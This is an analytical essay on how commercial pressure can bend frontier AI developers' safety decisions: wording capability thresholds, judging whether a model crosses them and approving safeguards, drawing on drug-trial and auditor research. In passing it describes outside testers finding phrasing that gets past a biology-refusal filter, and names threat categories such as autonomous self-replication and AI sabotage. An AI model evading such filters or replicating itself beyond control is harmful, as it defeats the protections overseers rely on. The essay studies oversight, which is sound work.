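# Where Commercial Conflicts Enter Frontier AI Risk Decisions: Setting the Threshold, Judging the Crossing and Approving the Safeguards

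## What does a developer decide when it judges its own model?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out which extremely dangerous abilities it watches for and what it will do once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each company writes its own framework, and its staff and executives apply it to its products.

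METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to write similar frameworks, and four more have joined them since. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Their contents vary. Nine contain capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the frameworks.

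The basic commitment is that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place before releasing the model, or in some cases before developing it further. X is the capability threshold. In OpenAI's framework, one threshold is the ability to give a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI classes a model that can do this as High. It must then guard the model against theft, and must have working safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. The next level, Critical, also requires safeguards during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough for that level, it must halt further development.

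This form of commitment is appealing because a company makes it before knowing which product a safeguard will delay or what the delay will cost. The company can also keep developing its models while they are too weak to pose serious risks.

Anthropic's first policy worked the same way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 loosened this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It reasons that if one careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and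 the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay in certain scenarios, such as when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic publishes more about its own decisions than its competitors do, so most of the documented cases, flattering and unflattering, are Anthropic's. A lack of published cases from another company is not evidence that it makes better decisions.

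### The three decisions

Applying a framework takes three separate judgements, and public argument about AI companies often runs them together.

Line placement means deciding where to set a capability threshold and how to word it, including any later amendments. This determines how dangerous a model must be before it needs extra protection, and a company can in principle decide it without a particular model in mind. Much depends on individual words. OpenAI asks whether a model gives "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a set of levels that come before these. According to the newsletter analysis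 *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the added levels trigger a proportionate assessment before a model becomes critical.

The crossing determination is the decision whether a particular model has reached a threshold. Test results inform this decision but don't settle it. At OpenAI, every covered model goes through automated tests before release, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report, and an internal group then either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. OpenAI's framework describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how far the tests can be trusted.

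A company can determine that a model has crossed a threshold either because it believes the model meets the threshold or because it cannot rule that out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have Critical abilities in cyberattack, which it could not yet rule out. By 1 September, after more tests, the company said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold, the first it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, confirms that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold merely because it could not rule this out.

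Negative findings can be just as uncertain. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A developer judging safeguard adequacy decides whether the protections around a model reduce its risk enough for the company to use or release it. The protections may be filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring that catches misuse, limits on who gets access, or security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Some risk always remains, and the developer must decide whether it is acceptable. OpenAI's reviewers consider how capable the model is, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic estimates the remaining risk in a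 periodic risk report and explains whether it believes the benefits justify it. The judgement covers the release plan as well as the model and its protections, so a model may be acceptable to release to a few hundred vetted laboratories but not to the general public.

### One model, followed through

Suppose a company has built Heron, a model that is unusually good at biology, and wants to start selling it in the spring. The company's framework requires strong safeguards for any model that can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The company runs a trial on harmless stand-in tasks. Volunteers using Heron plan the work and fix most of their mistakes, and they do both far better than volunteers with only a search engine. But nearly all the Heron users get stuck at one practical step.

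Under that wording, Heron may well meet the threshold. If the company had instead written, a year earlier, that a model must enable a novice to complete the whole process, the same trial results would put the same model below the threshold. Heron would then go on sale in the spring with ordinary protections.

Under the stricter wording, the staff who read the results disagree. Some think the help was not significant because the volunteers still failed. Others reply that the volunteers had only a couple of weeks, and that a determined person with more time and better questions might get past the step where they got stuck. If the executives side with the first group, Heron again ships in the spring with ordinary protections. If they side with the second, or conclude that they cannot rule out the danger, the company has to add the stronger safeguards.

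If they do, engineers build a filter that refuses dangerous biology questions. After days of trying, outside testers find a way to phrase requests that gets past the filter, and the engineers close that gap. Nobody knows how many similar gaps are left. An executive must then decide whether the filter is good enough to release Heron on schedule. If not, the executive will hold Heron back for more work or offer it only to vetted laboratories.

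So one lenient decision is enough for the company to put Heron on sale, but the consequences depend on which decision it is. If the company sets a lenient threshold or interprets the trial leniently, it releases Heron with no special safeguards, and nobody has to defend the safeguards of a model that officially does not need them. If it is lenient only in approving the safeguards, it releases Heron with a filter that might fail.

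### Who decides inside each company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, are central to all three decisions. Under the current version, they propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, and the board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management. For the other two decisions, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the risk report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination", in the policy's words, on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. The board and the trust ordinarily receive the report after that approval, but both must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument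 that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. The officer also rules on how to interpret the policy, which could affect any of the three decisions in practice.

At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group sits between the technical staff and the executives. Its members are leaders from across the company. The group approves the accounts of how each danger could come about that the thresholds are based on, reviews the test results and judges the safeguards. It sends recommendations to what OpenAI calls its Leadership, which can approve or reject them, and the board's safety and security committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI lets a longer list of people propose changes to the companion document, including the head of preparedness, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs that process, and material changes go to the board committee for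 oversight.

Accounts conflict over who does the groundwork at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The formal route through the advisory group to the executives is the same either way, but the quality of the evidence that reaches the group might depend on which account is right.

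Less is publicly known about how Google DeepMind makes these decisions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, an internal governance body must review and approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before the company deploys a model broadly. That review covers whether the safeguards are adequate, but ConductAtlas does not say who sits on the body or who has the final say on a threshold's wording. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments end in explicit determinations of whether a risk is acceptable, so the company treats acceptance as a separate decision.

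At all three companies, people inside the company normally make the final decision on whether to release a model. Directors and trustees mostly approve the rules or oversee their use.

### Choices that sit on the border

It is sometimes unclear which decision a choice belongs to. It makes sense to sort such choices by the question they help to answer, regardless of which document they appear in.

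Choosing which dangers to track is part of setting thresholds. A developer may have good reasons to leave a danger out, but the omission in effect gives that danger a threshold that no model can reach. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if there is a plausible route to the harm, tests can measure the ability, and the harm is severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its framework, saying that the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm and that it would handle them through other policies. Google DeepMind's list included harmful manipulation later that year, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The threshold table in Anthropic's current policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattack,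 which OpenAI tracks.

Deciding whether to retest an updated model is part of judging whether it has crossed a threshold, because a company that skips the tests is in effect deciding that it has not. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it has fine-tuned or compressed from one already found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. The companion document also provides for lighter tests when OpenAI releases an updated model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. These rules avoid a lot of unnecessary testing, but they leave the company to judge how much a model has changed before anyone has fully measured the change.

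Anthropic counts one of its thresholds as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card in which it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Although no single model crossed the threshold, the declaration still counts as a crossing determination because Anthropic was judging whether it had reached a threshold it had already set.

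When a developer rewrites the standard its safeguards must meet, it is making a decision about safeguard adequacy, even if the new text appears in the same document as the thresholds. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. This changed how much protection counted as enough, while the thresholds and the models' test results stayed the same.

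OpenAI faced the same kind of choice with Astra. In April 2025 it had not yet specified which safeguards would satisfy the Critical level. It expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but the evidence about Astra came first. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still in progress. By then OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. It was deciding what would be safe enough with a particular model already waiting, which a promise made in advance is supposed to prevent.

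## How can commercial interest bend a safety judgement?

OpenAI had a conflict of interest when it was rewriting its safeguard standard while Astra awaited release. This does not imply that anyone made a bad decision. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the judgement. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes Thompson's examples, with a patient's welfare or the validity of research as the primary interest and financial gain as the secondary one.

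When a developer judges its own model, the primary interest is public safety. Secondary interests include revenue, a lead over rivals and the value of the company's shares. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a US committee on conflicts in medicine, treats most secondary interests as legitimate and objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

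AI companies don't fit this scheme perfectly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, states that the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the responsible development of advanced AI. A doctor shouldn't balance a patient's welfare against a fee, but Anthropic is legally required to do something similar. This matters most when a company decides how much risk is worth accepting, and much less when it judges whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because revenue has no bearing on the right answer to that question.

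### A conflict, a bias and a lie

A conflict exists whether or not it influences anyone. Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary biology model, has told investors that sales will start in the spring. From then on, everyone at the company who reads the trial results has a conflict. A sincere scientist shows unconscious bias if they look for reasons why the volunteers' progress might be a fluke but never think to ask whether their failure at the last step might be one. An executive who understands what the most worrying result means and leaves it out of the system card is deliberately misreporting.

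Records, witnesses and penalties can catch or deter the executive, but they do little about the scientist, who sincerely believes the conclusion and would defend it under oath.

People with a conflict of interest often ask others to judge them by their record or decisions rather than by the conflict. The National Academies committee rejected this approach for several reasons. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and the motives behind institutional decisions are usually even harder to establish. Few of the people affected by a decision can tell whether it was right, and the experts who can may find out only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons for each answer. The committee's policies therefore address the conditions under which people make decisions.

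### What a strict answer costs

A strict safety judgement can delay a product, while a lenient one usually costs the developer nothing immediately. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. Delaying a new model would cost only some fraction of this, because existing models would keep earning. But revenue had grown by 45 percent in three months, and a company growing that fast has a lot at stake in its next model.

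The delay also gives rivals time. Mowshowitz considers 45 percent a poor quarter for Anthropic and attributes this partly to how good its models were compared with OpenAI's. The commercial stakes are even higher for the threshold on automated AI research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If so, Anthropic's business depends most on an ability that its own framework treats as dangerous.

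A company that decides not to release a model gives up all sales of it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top product. The decision is weak evidence of caution on its own, since a company might also hold a model back because it is expensive to run or more useful in-house.

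Safeguards continue to cost money after launch. Filters that read customers' requests use computing power, which is scarce. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count, so safeguards that took up one percent would use $8 billion worth. Monitoring can also put off business customers. Anthropic at first required them to let it store their data to check for misuse, a requirement Mowshowitz lists among the problems of its Fable model.

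Filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. In early September 2026, after customers had complained about refusals, Anthropic released updated models and said that its safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on medical and biology questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), some users could also expect roughly 60 percent fewer interventions on cybersecurity. A more accurate filter would intervene less often, so these figures do not show that more dangerous requests now get through. But customers who complain about refusals will be just as happy with a laxer filter as with a more accurate one. In the same week, OpenAI accepted some disruption for Astra's users, warning that the safeguards might flag legitimate work and slow or stop it, and initially limiting the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

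Investors can add to the commercial pressure. Axios noted that both companies were heading for stock market listings, and so had to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued in 2024 that it would not, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that interfered with returns. Gallagher recounts their argument in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article that draws on the Midas Project's tracking of AI companies' safety policies.

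Anthropic has some protection against this. Its founders will jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and its trust will elect most of the board, so new shareholders cannot simply order a launch. It also had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could afford to delay a launch for a while. But that is less than a sixth of what it has committed to spend on computing, and it will need revenue or investors to pay for the rest.

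Lenient answers can also lead to expensive disasters, but those losses are uncertain and may fall mostly on other people. The legal penalties are small relative to revenue. Gallagher points out that the maximum fine under California's law is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

### An account from inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. When Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause in February 2026, Karnofsky published a personal account of the reasons. Gallagher considers it the most revealing explanation of why companies abandon commitments like this.

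Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds, for biological weapons and automated research, within two years. People at the company generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model crossed. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company and, in Karnofsky's view, would have done the public little good.

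Karnofsky felt that this put "distortive pressures" on Anthropic's risk assessment. He described an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. That pressure affects two of the three decisions, judging whether a threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards are adequate. He did not describe the same pressure on where the company set its thresholds, although his account was meant to defend a rewrite of the policy that contained them.

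Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but people whose judgement had shifted without their noticing would sincerely say the same. His report of pressure deserves more weight than this denial, because he felt the pressure himself and admitting it was awkward for the company. However, the admission also supported a change he had spent about a year pushing for.

The pressure seems to have depended on whether the company could do what the strict answer required. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky describes the work this required, building filters that were hard to get around, as ambitious but achievable, whereas at the next level the company had no achievable goal.

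### Drug companies and their trials

Medicine has much better evidence on whether this kind of pressure changes results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would.

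Sloppy methods don't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. A reviewer who only checked whether a study followed good procedure could miss the problem.

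Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, as Medical Xpress reported in *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Her claim is stronger than the review's ratings of the evidence, which were moderate quality for the finding on results and low for the finding on conclusions. Companies might also sponsor trials of drugs that really are better, or compare their drugs with weak alternatives.

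*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by looking at psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac. Effexor did better in twelve of them, but in only one of the three trials that others funded. Across the dataset, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

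Most of that difference arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The difference shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. The published record could therefore mislead even if every published trial was honest.

### Auditors and their clients

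Auditors are closer to the people who make crossing determinations, because they have to decide whether somebody else's account is acceptable. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half of the auditors were told that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. If the client made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred.

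Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the client was imaginary and the auditors stood to gain nothing. They also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form mentioned it and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues had members of the public act as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. The agents then privately estimated its value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents apparently believed their own figures. They thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

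Paying agents according to their client's results made no significant difference, but the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions and the payments were only a few dollars, so money may still matter. The experiment does show that taking somebody's side can be enough to bend a judgement. In a third experiment, every agent received the same flat fee, and the two sides still ended up about $5 million apart.

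The experiments show that a bonus for accuracy failed to remove the bias, which is a good reason not to rely on penalties alone. In testimony to the US securities regulator, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman made the stronger claim that attempts to deter such bias are "doomed to failure" because it is unconscious, which the experiments don't establish.

### How far this applies to AI companies

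A sponsor can influence a drug study through the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin", according to Medical Xpress. All of these routes have counterparts in AI, and each can shift the answer without anyone lying. A developer frames the question when it words a threshold. It designs the study when it chooses the tests and decides how long volunteers get with the model. Much of the conduct is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. The developer then reports and interprets the results in its system card.

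The drug trials don't show how large the effect is at AI companies. Oostrom could compare many trials of the same drugs under different funders, whereas outsiders rarely get to repeat a developer's tests on the same model with similar access. There is no good estimate of how often AI companies would have reached a different answer with no money at stake.

The effect may be larger than in auditing, because AI staff work for the company whose product they are judging and many will benefit if it does well. But some joined because they were worried about catastrophe, and a catastrophe could harm them too. The direction of the bias is also less certain than with drugs. A drug company always prefers to hear that its drug works, whereas a finding that an AI model is dangerously capable is also good publicity for it. A company might therefore be more willing to announce that a model has crossed a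 threshold, as long as it can still sell the model afterwards.

### What makes a decision more exposed

The National Academies committee judged how serious a conflict is by asking, among other things, how valuable the secondary interest is, how much discretion the decision-maker has, how far the consequences reach and whether anyone holds the decision-maker accountable. Some of its other questions don't help compare a developer's three decisions, because the company and the public interest are the same in each. Five criteria are more useful here: the size of the stake, discretion, visibility to outsiders, closeness to a launch and ease of later correction.

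A company's commercial stake in a safety decision is the difference between what the strict answer and the lenient answer would cost it. Even a huge company may have little at stake if both answers lead to the same launch date. Karnofsky's remedy for the pressure at Anthropic was to reduce the stake, on the grounds that staff can describe a risk more honestly when the description doesn't trigger a ruinous pause. That is plausible, but a finding that triggers no action doesn't protect anyone.

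Discretion is the range of answers someone could give without visibly breaking a rule. Moore and colleagues chose cases without a clear answer, so their results are little evidence about cases where the rules leave no room for argument. The National Academies committee thought that standard methods of research and analysis leave less room for improper influence.

Outsiders can correct a bias only if they can see both the decision and the evidence behind it. As the drug trials showed, publishing the conclusion alone isn't enough, because the missing evidence might have changed it. Reviewers also need to be independent, which depends partly on who pays them.

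Closeness to a launch should matter because a strict rule applied a week ahead delays a specific product that customers expect and colleagues have worked on for months, whereas years ahead it might delay some unspecified product. There is less evidence for this criterion than for the others, since neither the drug studies nor the auditor experiments measured it. Karnofsky's account suggests that distance protects judgement only partly, because Anthropic's staff felt the pressure while the costly thresholds were still up to two years away.

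A biased decision does more harm when it is hard to correct later. A company can tighten a filter the day after somebody gets past it, but it cannot take back model weights that a thief has copied. The company also has to notice a mistake before it can correct it, and it may not learn that it wrongly cleared a model until someone misuses the model. Expecting to fix a doubtful safeguard next month can also make the company more willing to approve it.

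## How are the thresholds drawn, and have companies moved them?

To draw a capability threshold, a company starts from a way people could come to harm and works back to something it can test. For Heron, the imaginary biology model, the scenario might be a small group that wants to release a known pathogen but has no virologist. The company asks what stops such groups now. If they lack practical laboratory skill, the company watches for the ability to coach amateurs through laboratory work. It then decides how much extra risk it would tolerate, and looks for wording that its staff can apply to test results.

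The tolerable level of risk is the hardest part to specify. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills a million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. A company willing to tolerate another 1,000 deaths a year could accept a model that doubled each group's chance of success, but not one that tripled it. These numbers are invented, and a company would struggle to find better ones because such attacks are so rare. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish a figure for the added risk they would tolerate, and instead use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe".

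A trial with a few dozen volunteers couldn't detect a change from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so staff have to infer the danger from easier stand-in tasks. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Companies have discretion at every step, but the early choices are the easiest to overlook. If a company decides that elite expertise is the main barrier to a weapon, it will write a threshold about elite expertise. A model that removes some other barrier will then never reach that threshold, however carefully the staff run the tests.

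### Three companies' wording compared

All three companies have a threshold for helping people who are not elite specialists to make biological weapons.

| | Who gets help | What help counts | Baseline | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None given | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
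| OpenAI (High), April 2025 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | None in the threshold itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any uplift in the company's reference scenarios | None given | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Heron's volunteers did well until nearly all of them got stuck at one practical step. Anthropic's staff could reasonably call that significant help. OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether help that stops short of a finished weapon "enables" anyone to create one. At Google DeepMind, the answer would depend on how much harm the company expected in its chosen scenarios, so even a small rise in the chance of a very deadly attack might count. Anthropic's wording is harder to meet in one respect, because it requires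 help with deploying the weapon as well as making it.

OpenAI's fixed baseline matters more as AI improves. If a company instead compared each new model with the best AI already on sale, each might seem to add only a little help. Together, those small additions could enable amateurs to build a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic uses a similar baseline, the best AI models of 2023, in its separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

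That threshold is also harder to cross because it requires several conditions at once. The model must be able to replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With its help, a well-funded team must be able to do all the relevant work, including design, validation, formulation and dissemination, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

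If assessors are 80 percent confident that a team could get through each of those four stages, and the stages are independent, they should be only 41 percent confident that it could get through all four. The real figure would probably be higher, because a model that is good at one stage is likely to be good at the others.

Requiring every stage is reasonable, because an attacker has to complete all of them. Anthropic also allows for the team's own skills, including those of people with recent doctorates. The condition about replacing a world-leading specialist is more questionable, because an attacker might manage without one if a model made a dozen ordinary scientists much faster.

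A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. Adding an alternative condition like this makes a threshold easier to reach.

### Anthropic loosens its tests

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger well before a model was dangerous, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

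Anthropic also downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching this threshold automatically required stronger safeguards under the 2023 policy, but led to more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards under the new one. Anthropic said it had set the original level while still working out what the threat was, and no longer thought that level justified the stronger safeguards. At the same time, it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

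SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's grade after this revision. It argued that with vaguer thresholds, outsiders can no longer check the company and have to trust it.

Anthropic's review of the policy's first year gives that worry some support. The company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy mentioned. The new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Both changes had sensible reasons. Frequent deadlines had left staff less time to improve the tests, and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. But Anthropic had loosened two rules that it had just failed to meet in full, a week before it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

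The next revision, on 31 March 2025, did add a stricter rule, a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It called the promise unnecessarily complex because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. The policy's changelog records the dropped promise, but Anthropic's public update page describes the revision as minor and mentions only the commitment that replaced the promise, to review the thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level.

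The company would next have had to keep the old promise seven weeks later, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The Midas Project, the watchdog group whose tracking Gallagher drew on, keeps a public log of policy changes partly because companies don't always announce them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise theirs

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI reduced the number of dangers it fully tracked. It removed persuasion and, citing its new criteria for tracking a danger, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research. It also changed its threshold for help to experts. The 2023 framework rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat, but the new one counts help for experts only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.

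OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day. The persuasion category was not about to block a launch, though the timing looks suspicious. OpenAI had rated its recent models medium on persuasion, and the old framework allowed the release of models with that rating. Removing the category gave the company more freedom with future models.

Google DeepMind revised its framework on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before it launched Gemini 3. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly assist an actor with few resources, and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The September version also covers actors with medium resources and no longer requires the assistance to be significant. Both changes make the threshold easier to reach. But whether a model reaches it now depends on expected harm in scenarios the company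 selects, which gives its staff more discretion.

The company said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling. It also added harmful manipulation as a risk, five months after OpenAI had dropped the closest equivalent. The two companies have similar commercial interests but moved in opposite directions on much the same danger, which is hard to explain by commercial pressure alone.

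### Anthropic gives up the promise to pause

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The company removed this language on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer implied that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

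Anthropic's explanation was partly that it had found the thresholds themselves "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

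Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But ambiguous results weakened the case for action, and governments moved slowly. The company also feared that no developer could put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It considered defining those safeguards to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Version 3.0 also changed which dangers the policy covered. GovAI noted that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why, and added a category for AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated AI research.

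Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, and nothing suggests that the old promise was about to stop a launch. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless competitors carried on. But its leaders expected the obligation it was removing to become very expensive.

### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic has worded its upper threshold for biological weapons three different ways in fourteen months. In March 2025 the threshold was a model that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In February 2026 it became a model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic switched to the current wording about replacing world-leading specialists.

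The May revision made one part of the threshold harder to meet and another easier. The model now has to replace rare expertise, whereas significant help used to be enough. But the harm no longer has to be far greater than that of COVID-19, only comparable to it.

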